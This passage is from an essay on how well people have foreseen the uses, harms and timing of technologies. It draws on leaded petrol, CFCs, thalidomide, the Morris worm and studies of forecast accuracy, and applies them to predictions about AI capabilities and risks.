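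Leaving out the failures also hides the forecasts that were too optimistic. Mokyr recalls that people in the mid-twentieth century expected space travel to be common by the 1990s. He also says that 70% of new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within a year, although someone must have expected them to sell. A complete list would contain more correct predictions than Rosenberg's, but also more overoptimistic ones, which he hardly discusses.

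It is easy to find important technologies whose makers knew what they were for. Whittle and Hans von Ohain, who developed a jet engine independently in Germany, both meant to power aircraft with it. In October 1935, before either engine had run, an engineer named Bramson assessed Whittle's plans for possible investors. His *Report on the Whittle System of Aircraft Propulsion (Theoretical Stage)* (Bramson, 1935) was enthusiastic, and when he reread it in 1968 he found only minor points of emphasis to change. The experts who dismissed the jet engine were wrong about whether it would work, but nobody doubted its purpose. The Navy's gas turbine is a second example, since the ships the 1940 committee had in mind did eventually get their engines.

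The uses of the transistor were only partly foreseen. Rosenberg himself says that Bell Labs was looking for a replacement for the vacuum tubes in the telephone system, and the transistor did serve that purpose. But it also made the modern computer possible, which was a much bigger change than a better telephone exchange.

In each of these cases the new device replaced something that already did a known job, as the jet engine replaced the piston engine and the transistor replaced the tube. Rosenberg notes that the laser, by contrast, was not an obvious substitute for anything. This suggests a rough rule that people can often foresee the first use of a technology if it does an existing job better, but have much more trouble foreseeing later uses, or the uses of an invention that has no predecessor. The rule comes from a handful of cases, so it needs testing on a list of technologies compiled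 by someone who didn't know how they turned out.

### Which causes apply to AI?

Some of Rosenberg's causes apply to AI more clearly than others. AI systems are still improving, so a forecaster who judges them by their present faults could repeat Buckingham's mistake. Many uses also depend on things outside the AI system. For example, an agent that books travel needs airlines and banks whose software works with it. But AI has an advantage over the laser here, because the internet, smartphones and much business software already exist.

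The habit of treating a new technology as a supplement to an existing one has probably already caused one mistake. Microsoft attached its chatbot Sydney to its search engine, and people normally ask a search engine a few questions and leave. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that Sydney's developers didn't anticipate long conversations. If so, the developers may have thought of the chatbot as a better way to search, much as Marconi's contemporaries thought of radio as a telegraph without wires.

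The fourth cause hardly applies to the most widely used AI systems. Savery built an engine to raise water, then looked for other uses for it. The companies that sell general AI systems want them to be useful for as many tasks as possible, and leave much of the search for uses to their customers. We can therefore easily predict that there will be unforeseen uses, but it is no easier to predict what they will be. Suppose there are 500 possible uses that nobody has thought of, and each independently has a 1% chance of becoming important. The chance that at least one does is over 99% (1 − 0.99^500), but a prediction that a particular one will is 99% likely to be wrong. Developers therefore can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have expected new uses of a general system, although they may fairly say this about a specific use.

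Somebody still has to notice a need, as Sarnoff did, but with AI far more people can try. Sarnoff needed transmitters, and a factory to make receivers, before he could find out whether he was right. Someone with an idea for using a chatbot can often test it in a few minutes by typing a request. This is close to the faster way of finding out what a technology is good for that Rosenberg wanted. It should shorten the time between the release of an AI system and the discovery of its uses. It should also help people find harmful uses sooner, and they have no reason to announce what they find.

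## How harmful have unforeseen effects been, and could they be undone?

Most of the surprises Rosenberg describes are pleasant. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer at General Motors, was responsible for two products with much worse effects. In 1921 he discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stops engines from knocking, and in 1928 he helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases for refrigerators. Both products did what he wanted, but leaded petrol poisoned children for most of a century, and CFCs thinned the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

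### How long did the harms last?

Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases, such as sulphur dioxide, that could kill people if they leaked. CFCs were far less poisonous and didn't burn. Midgley demonstrated this to a meeting of chemists in 1930 by breathing in a lungful of one and using it to blow out a candle. As late as 1973 the scientist James Lovelock, who had found traces of CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

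A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases end up. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they are so stable, but this also means that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and emerges unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more.

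The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) notes that the hole has since shown signs of recovery, but CFCs can stay in the air for decades. A 2022 scientific assessment co-sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

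Single years are a poor guide to this recovery because the weather affects the hole so much. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was about 5 million square kilometres larger than average, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026), an article on a Portuguese-language weather site. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the recovery.

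The harm from leaded petrol was hardly unforeseen, since people had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1922, before the first sale, an official of the US Public Health Service warned that lead from car exhausts could be a serious menace to health. Midgley himself took time off in early 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. Petrol stations began selling the new fuel that February, and the next year five workers died after exposure to the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. A government committee examined drivers and garage workers for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further research, which the government left largely to the industry.

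The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the mid-1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust. The country ended sales of leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. But children who had absorbed lead while their brains were developing did not regain the intelligence they had lost.

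The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company he suspected the drug of causing a surge in babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew it within two weeks, but thalidomide had already harmed more than 10,000 children around the world, many of whom died in infancy.

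The United States had few cases of birth defects from thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. Her doubts grew when she read reports of nerve damage in adults. So a general demand for evidence protected people from a harm that nobody had yet identified. Thalidomide also had unforeseen uses, and doctors now prescribe it, under strict controls, for a complication of leprosy and a bone marrow cancer.

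The Morris worm is a case of unforeseen behaviour. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that was supposed to spread quietly between computers over the internet. The program checked whether a machine already reported having a copy, but Morris thought administrators might fake that reply, so he had the program install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies accumulated until the machines were too busy to do anything else. By a rough estimate the worm reached 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet.

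Programmers worked out how to stop the worm within about a day, and later that month the US Defense Department set up a centre to coordinate responses to future attacks. The worm didn't delete anyone's files, but Morris could easily have made it do so. The engineer Robert Metcalfe had warned in 1973 that the internet's forerunner was too easy to break into, partly because people chose obvious passwords.

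Later worms caused billions of dollars of damage. In a newer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people responded by making software more secure and paying those who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. They call this approach *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They also admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping websites, and that government action to improve security might have reduced the damage.

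| Technology | Adoption | First credible warning | Correction | Years from adoption to correction | What nobody could repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1996 in the US, 2021 worldwide | 73 in the US, 98 worldwide | Damage to children's developing brains |
| CFCs | about 1930 | 1974 | 1987 (treaty) | about 57 | Extra skin cancers, and ozone loss that will last for decades |
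| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961, for birth defects | 1961 | 4 | Deaths and lifelong disabilities |
| Computer networks (Morris worm) | 1969 | 1973 | 1988, within days of the attack | 19 | Lost working time |

Ignorance explains most of the delay over CFCs, since about 44 of the 57 years passed before anyone knew of the danger, but very little of the delay over lead. The delay also depends on the kind of harm. Thalidomide caused rare and obvious injuries within months, and a doctor could connect them to the drug by asking mothers what they had taken. Lead made many children slightly less intelligent, which no parent or doctor could see in a single child.

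### Why is it hard to correct a technology in time?

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) gave the standard account of this problem, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. People can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people can't predict what it will do to society. By the time they find out, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

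CFCs fit the dilemma well, because by the time their harm was recognised in 1974, they were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. Nobody knew early enough that thalidomide caused birth defects, but it was easy to withdraw because patients could take a different sedative. Leaded petrol was hard to remove once it was widely used, but people were warned about it in 1922, before any driver depended on it, and went ahead regardless.

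The law professor Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that the dilemma is real but that history refutes its most extreme form, in which adequate control is impossible. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory, for example, may emit pollutants that regulators already understand and know how to limit. Parson thinks the hard cases are those in which scientists discover a new mechanism of harm after a product is in wide use, as with CFCs. He therefore expects a new mechanism of harm to be a better predictor of trouble than a new technology.

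Parson also counts as new the discovery that a known poison does harm in amounts people had thought safe, so lead is not a clear counterexample, even though it was the most familiar poison in the table and took the longest to remove. Researchers had no strong evidence until the 1970s that lead could lower the intelligence of children who showed no signs of poisoning. This explains part of the delay, though critics had warned about this sort of slow exposure in the 1920s.

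### What happened when people considered the danger in advance?

Nuclear weapons are a clear example of a harm that was foreseen but not prevented. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power by transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a way to do it. If an atom gave off two neutrons after absorbing one, those two could set off two more atoms, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, the number would be about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard realized that this could make a bomb, so he assigned a patent on the idea to the British navy to keep it secret.

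Physicists found at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms could split, but many still doubted that a chain reaction would keep going. *Don't Worry*, a blog post by the researcher Anders Sandberg, describes a reassuring 1940 article in *Scientific American*. The article reported that the reaction had died out in a French experiment with a mass of uranium under water, and that most scientists thought this was very likely true in general. The experiment was sound, but engineers could change the conditions. They learned to slow the neutrons down more effectively, which made reactors possible, and to separate out the kind of uranium that splits most easily, which made a bomb possible. A sustained chain reaction ran in Chicago in December 1942.

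Szilard's foresight even helped bring about the bomb. He was afraid that Germany would build one first, so in 1939 he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, which helped start the American programme. Germany never came close to building a bomb. The two that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 killed well over 100,000 people.

America's Manhattan Project also had to consider a much larger danger, that an atomic explosion might burn the whole atmosphere. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. The first test went ahead in July 1945. Teller and two colleagues did not set out the full argument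 in a report until 1946, and they still called for further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Nuclear physicists of the period were right about the atmosphere, but they also made serious mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, released about 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers had predicted, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients. The fallout made islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill.

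When the calculated risk of a disaster is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can matter more. Sandberg and his co-authors made this point about particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but one such calculation in 10,000 is badly wrong, and in those cases the true chance is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about one in a million (0.0001 × 0.01), a thousand times the calculated figure.

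Biologists once paused some of their research because they feared what it might do. In the early 1970s Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading scientists asked their field to hold off on the riskiest work with *recombinant DNA*, DNA joined from different sources. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on the danger, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory.

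The feared epidemics did not appear, and American authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. Parson says one can read this as responsible management or as a gamble that happened to turn out well. Since 1975, laboratories have done an enormous number of these experiments, many under looser rules, so the original fear about ordinary experiments was probably exaggerated, though this doesn't show that every modified organism is safe. The pause delayed biology by less than a year, and it was possible because relatively few laboratories could do the work and most of them depended on public funding.

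### How often are the alarms false?

The American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s did more harm. Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it, and the government feared that criminals and foreign enemies would use it to hide. It restricted exports of strong encryption software, proposed a back door that would let it read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions had removed most of the restrictions by 2000, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

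Kapoor and Narayanan use this history of encryption restrictions to argue that governments should need stronger reasons to restrict a technology for harms that haven't happened yet. Officials had some reason to worry, since criminals do use encryption to hide, and extortionists now use it to lock their victims' files. But officials underestimated how much everyone else would need it. The restrictions also did damage that outlasted them. Companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products for export, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

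We can't judge from one reversed policy how common such mistakes are. Hansen and Tickner tried to count them for health and the environment in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting. They checked each case against scientific reviews, starting with those by international bodies. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected danger didn't exist.

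Only four cases on Hansen and Tickner's list met this definition. Of the others, 28 were real risks, 32 were still undecided and 11 were alarms that no regulator had acted on. In the remaining 13, the critics had considered only part of the danger, or reducing one risk would have increased another.

Two of the four false alarms weren't really about a new technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had extra maize planted because it expected a crop disease to be as bad as the year before. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The other two were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin and a long delay in approving irradiated food. The flu programme shows that precaution can also do irreversible harm. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease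 that was several times more common among the vaccinated. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

It is fair to say that people sympathetic to precaution chose the cases in the Agency's first volume, from 2001, which covered only dangers that people had ignored. In a review titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, Maynard complained that the volume gave readers no way of knowing how often regulators get things right. But critics of regulation nominated most of the 88 cases in the later study, and Hansen and Tickner only sorted them.

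Their sympathies could still have affected the sorting. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), labelled many very uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating a statistical association as a proven cause. If he is right, the method would hide false alarms even if there were many. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complained in an article on Cambridge Network that the definition was too narrow, though the article also wrongly reported that the study had left open whether the MMR vaccine was dangerous.

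Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that Allan Mazur looked back at 31 public alarms about health from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected, and judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. His share of false alarms is therefore 42%, compared with less than 5% for Hansen and Tickner. If we keep only the cases that Hansen and Tickner called real risks or false alarms, their figure rises to 12.5% (4 of 32). Much of the remaining gap is probably because Mazur included alarms on which no regulator acted. They also disagree about individual cases, such as the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries, which Mazur calls false but Hansen and Tickner consider undecided.

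Mazur's figure is more useful for judging how far to trust a public alarm, and the other study for judging how often regulators act on dangers that aren't real. Hansen and Tickner also claim that false alarms are much rarer than missed dangers, but neither result supports this, because they never counted missed dangers in a comparable way. Some false alarms are also impossible to find. Maynard points out that if a company abandons a drug because of a worrying laboratory test, nobody will ever learn whether the drug was safe.

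Nuclear power shows how hard it can be to judge whether a fear was exaggerated. Parson gives estimates that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the worst reactor accident, will eventually cause about 4,000 deaths, and that coal pollution killed 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone. By those figures, choosing coal over nuclear power for safety was a bad mistake. Hansen and Tickner still do not count nuclear power as a false alarm, because people also had reason to worry about its cost and waste.

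### Why did late correction usually work?

In most of these cases people corrected the mistake only after it had harmed someone, and they could do so because the harm was partial. Thalidomide injured thousands of children, but doctors could still trace the cause and companies could stop selling the drug. The worm disabled some computers, and programmers used others to work out a fix. CFCs damaged the ozone layer slowly enough for chemists to discover the problem, governments to negotiate a treaty and manufacturers to develop substitutes.

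Parson admits that cleaning up after the fact counts as a success only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or change permanently before people act. Igniting the atmosphere would have left nobody to clean up or learn from the mistake, so the physicists had to settle whether it was possible before the first test.

Even with CFCs, people were lucky that the compounds contained chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys far more ozone atom for atom. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry could have developed similar compounds with bromine. He thought these would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to recognize the cause.

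## How accurate have forecasts of technology been?

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on selected examples. Doubters cite failures such as James Lovelock's mistake about CFCs in 1973, while believers cite successes such as the critics of the National Data Center, who were right about privacy in 1966. A proper test needs a list of forecasts written down in advance, including the dull ones, and a rule for scoring them. A few researchers have tried this and mostly found that between a fifth and a half of the forecasts came true, though how bad that is depends on how hard the forecasts were.

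### Why are old forecasts hard to score?

Muehlhauser was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that it could learn very little from past forecasts, partly because so many are vague.

Some forecasts are easy to check. In 1972 forecasters predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. It is harder to check a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people, millions or billions.

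Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% confident in each, but a very poor one if they were 90% confident. A forecaster can also get a high score by choosing easy questions, such as whether the world's population will still be above 5 billion in ten years.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems when he collected predictions from political experts. He asked questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Random guesses would be right a third of the time on a question like that, so he could compare the experts with chance. Their accuracy fell towards chance over about five years, though Muehlhauser found the fall was smaller than he had assumed. But Tetlock asked about politics and economics, and very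 few of his ten-year questions had come due when he published his results in 2005. Nobody has studied a large and varied set of old technology forecasts as carefully.

### What did the studies find?

Four less careful studies give an overall success rate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked predictions Americans made in those years. Steven Schnaars, a professor of marketing, surveyed business forecasts for his book *Megamistakes*, which The Christian Science Monitor reviewed in *Flawed Forecasts* (1989). *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported a panel's scores for a famous 1967 list of forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Muehlhauser commissioned, also covered subjects other than technology, such as population and the economy.

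| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans' predictions about technology and its effects, 1890–1940 | Already true, or becoming true | Less than half |
| Schnaars, as reported by The Christian Science Monitor | Forecasts in the business press and in corporate and research studies | Proved accurate | About 20% |
| Albright | 100 innovations that a 1967 book expected by 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges, where 1 is best and 5 worst | About 45% |
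| Mullins | 423 forecasts of ten years or more, from 16 reports | Happened close to the predicted date | 36% overall, 37% for technology |

Schnaars's figure is probably the lowest because he was mainly interested in whether new products would find large markets. One 1972 forecast, for example, was that Goodyear's moving pavements would be a $6 billion business in the 1980s. He thought that forecasters fell in love with the technology and forgot to ask who would pay for it. The critic who reviewed *Megamistakes* (1989) for the Los Angeles Times replies that this is unfair to some of them. In 1966 the company TRW consulted 27 leading scientists and predicted that vertical take-off aircraft would be as common as luxury cars by 1977. The aircraft ran into technical problems that marketing sense would not have revealed.

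Some forecasts that Schnaars counted as failures have also come true since he wrote. He reasonably included the picture telephone, since a study for AT&T had predicted 3 million in the United States by 1985 and hardly anyone bought one. People now make video calls routinely. The forecasters were wrong about the date by decades and expected a special telephone, but they were right that people would eventually want to see each other. Forecasters keep repeating other predictions. Woudhuysen (1989), in *Back to the future again*, notes that British design critics were promising individually customised products at no extra cost, much as the futurist Herman Kahn had in 1967.

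Albright tested forecasts from *The Year 2000*, which Kahn wrote with Anthony Wiener. Kahn and Wiener compiled their list of 100 innovations without knowing how any would turn out, so it doesn't have the bias towards surprising stories that Rosenberg's examples may have. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that the best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

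Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They called the 100 innovations on their main list "very likely" and said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. These statements don't give a clear probability for each innovation, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, whose chances they put at even odds, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser calculates that this range goes up to 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

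A Brier score measures how much this overconfidence reduced accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. If Kahn and Wiener gave each item a 90% probability and 45% came true, they scored 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

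### Was computing easier to predict?

Albright divided the 100 innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50%. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't tell why from their data.

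Albright thinks computing was easier to forecast because its underlying technologies kept getting better and cheaper for decades. Lower costs let more people experiment, and their work kept the trend going. His explanation fits the history of the computer quite well. IBM's forecast for the 650 was off by a factor of forty in the 1950s, when there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. By 1965 Gordon Moore could see a trend, and he predicted home computers.

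The computer is therefore a poor example of technology's unpredictability. Its early sales surprised its makers, but from the 1960s it belonged to the field that forecasters understood best. Some of the 80% were easy forecasts, though. One of the best-rated was "pervasive business use of computers", and thousands of businesses already had a computer by 1967.

Mullins gives more direct evidence that trends help. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years in either direction. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 17% for forecasts from expert opinion and an estimated 21% for random guesses.

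The report nevertheless concludes that every method, including expert opinion, beat guessing. This misreads the statistical test. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, then tested whether its results were bad enough to rule this out. The experts' 10 successes in 58 attempts weren't bad enough, but this only means that we can't be sure they were worse than guessing, and gives us no reason to think they were better. It would also be rash to judge experts in general by this result, because almost all of these forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report.

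The trend-based forecasts clearly beat the 21% expected from random guessing, though Muehlhauser doesn't find the study's model of guessing convincing. Forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead were right 37% of the time, about as often as those looking exactly ten years ahead (34%). The longer forecasts had more leeway, though, because the rule counts a 30-year forecast as correct even if it is nine years out.

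Mullins reports that forecasters are as likely to expect events too late as too early, and so do Fye and colleagues. But Mullins could measure an error in years only for the 236 of 423 events that had happened. If someone predicted an event for 1990 and it still hasn't happened, the forecast was decades too early, but the average doesn't include it. Leaving out such cases makes forecasters look less optimistic about dates than they were.

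### How well have people predicted AI?

Early AI researchers made some famously optimistic predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

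In 1973 Oscar Firschein and colleagues asked AI specialists when they expected various products to appear, including an automatic system for medical diagnosis. It is still hard to say when such a system arrived. By the end of the 1970s a program called MYCIN could recommend drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists in infectious disease. But it covered only a few kinds of infection, and doctors never used it routinely. A prediction of 1980 would therefore be right or badly wrong depending on how much of medicine the system had to cover.

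Recent forecasters have worded their questions more precisely, and they have tended to underestimate progress instead. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on a test of competition mathematics. They expected the best AI system to get 12.7% of the questions right by the middle of 2022, but it got 50.3% right.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament on threats to humanity and on nearer-term developments. About half of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and the others were mostly experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the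 median expert said 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

An event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times, so one surprise like this doesn't prove much. But the institute scored the tournament in 2025 and found a similar pattern on three other AI tests. Averaged over all four tests, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The same progress in language models lay behind all four results, so the forecasting errors are probably better treated as one large mistake than as four separate ones. In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results again suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

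Simon predicted that machines would do people's work, whereas the tournament asked about scores on tests, so the two don't show that AI forecasters have gone from too optimistic to too cautious. Predictions about work can still be far too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. AI now reads many kinds of scan well, but hospitals still need radiologists and often struggle to find enough of them.

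Connacher Murphy, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI rarely lead to precise forecasts that could turn out to be false. The panel asks experts about the adoption and impact of AI as well as its capabilities. Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI's effects to take decades, is a co-author of the paper. If the panel continues long enough, it could test predictions that earlier studies hardly examined.

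### Which predictions are the most reliable?

The accuracy of technology forecasts seems to depend on whether people were predicting what a technology would be able to do, when it would do it, what people would use it for, or how it would change society.

Forecasters have done best with technical capabilities, at least where performance or cost was already following a steady trend. In a 2016 report on AI timelines, Muehlhauser suggests that a capability is easier to predict than the technical solution behind it, because people have stronger incentives to get the capability. For example, someone in 1967 could have predicted that computing would become far cheaper without foreseeing the microprocessor. The forecasters who were recently wrong about AI expected improvement and only underestimated its speed, so their mistakes don't show that AI's capabilities are unpredictable.

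Dates are harder to predict, as the picture telephone and the chess champion both show. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. If that is right, it makes sense to ask AI researchers whether an ability is possible, but to rely more on measured trends to estimate the year it will arrive.

Hardly anyone has tested predictions of how people will use a technology. Schnaars came closest. The forecasts he checked did poorly, but their accuracy depended on how many people would buy a product as well as on what they would do with it. It's much easier to predict sales in an industry that already has customers. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* reports that the magazine's one-year forecasts got the general direction of an industry right 80% of the time.

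The history of the laser suggests that people can foresee more uses than Rosenberg allows, once the technology exists. Its inventors' patent lawyers saw no connection with communications. But in 1967, seven years after the first working laser, Kahn and Wiener listed communication, measurement, cutting and welding among its uses, and mentioned "light pipes" as a possible way to carry cheap long-distance messages. That was fourteen years before the book on telecommunications that left out fibre optics. Kahn and Wiener also listed power transmission, for which lasers still aren't used on any important scale.

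Wise found predictions of social effects significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change, and technical expertise helped very little with either. The most thorough study of a single technology is Ithiel de Sola Pool's *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), which compares what people expected of the telephone before the Second World War with what happened. According to a summary by Elon University, people thought the telephone would help democracy and allow the population to spread out from the cities.

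Pool's material also shows why such predictions are hard to mark right or wrong. The telephone helped people move to the suburbs, but it also made skyscrapers practical, because offices on the upper floors no longer had to send messengers up and down all day. Someone could have correctly predicted that the telephone would spread people out, or that it would concentrate them, and still been wrong about what would happen to cities overall.

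Pool thought that the best forecasts came from people in the telephone business who understood both the technology and the market. Journalists and reformers, not the developers of the telephone system or the police, predicted that telephones would defeat crime. Pool's view needn't contradict Wise, who looked at technical expertise, because someone can know how a telephone works without knowing what people will pay for.

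More recent expert forecasts have also had mixed results. In a Pew Research Center (2005) survey, only 32% of internet experts expected online voting to be secure and widespread by 2014, and the doubters were right. The same share expected people to use the internet to reinforce their political views and avoid opposing ones, while half rejected or disputed the idea. Many people have since done this, although researchers still disagree about how common it is.

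The claim that nobody can foresee what AI will do is therefore too strong about its technical capabilities, but roughly right about exact dates. The evidence on its uses and social effects is too thin to say how unpredictable they are, and nobody has properly tested the claim that the social effects are impossible to predict.

### Does a missed date discredit a warning?

People sometimes dismiss warnings about AI because earlier predictions about it didn't come true on time. How much a missed date should count against a warning depends on how likely the danger, if real, was to appear by then. Suppose you think a danger has a 50% chance of being real and, if real, an 80% chance of appearing by 2030. If nothing has happened by the end of 2030, the chance that it is real falls to about 17% (0.1 ÷ 0.6). If a real danger had only a 10% chance of appearing by then, the chance falls only to about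 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

A forecast can identify a risk correctly but get the timing wrong. In 1973, Robert Metcalfe warned that easily guessed passwords made computer networks vulnerable. The Morris worm spread 15 years later, partly by guessing obvious passwords. If Metcalfe had also predicted a major attack within five years, he would have been wrong about the date.

A warning can also fail to come true because people listened to it. Chemists in the 1970s and 1980s predicted serious damage to the ozone layer if industry kept releasing CFCs. Governments then restricted CFCs, which prevented much of that damage. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) makes the related point that a forecast needn't be accurate to be successful.

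In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The institute compared these long-range forecasts with participants' short-range scores. The more accurate participants were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried about extinction, so the scores did not show whose long-range forecasts to believe.

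## Can AI surprise its makers in ways that earlier machines did not?

Forecasters were often wrong about who would use the telephone and for what, but they knew what the telephone itself would do. Since before anyone built a computer, people have argued about what computers themselves would do.

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She meant that the analysis behind its results would come from people. She still hoped it would calculate quantities that were too laborious for anyone to work out, so its results could be new to everyone.

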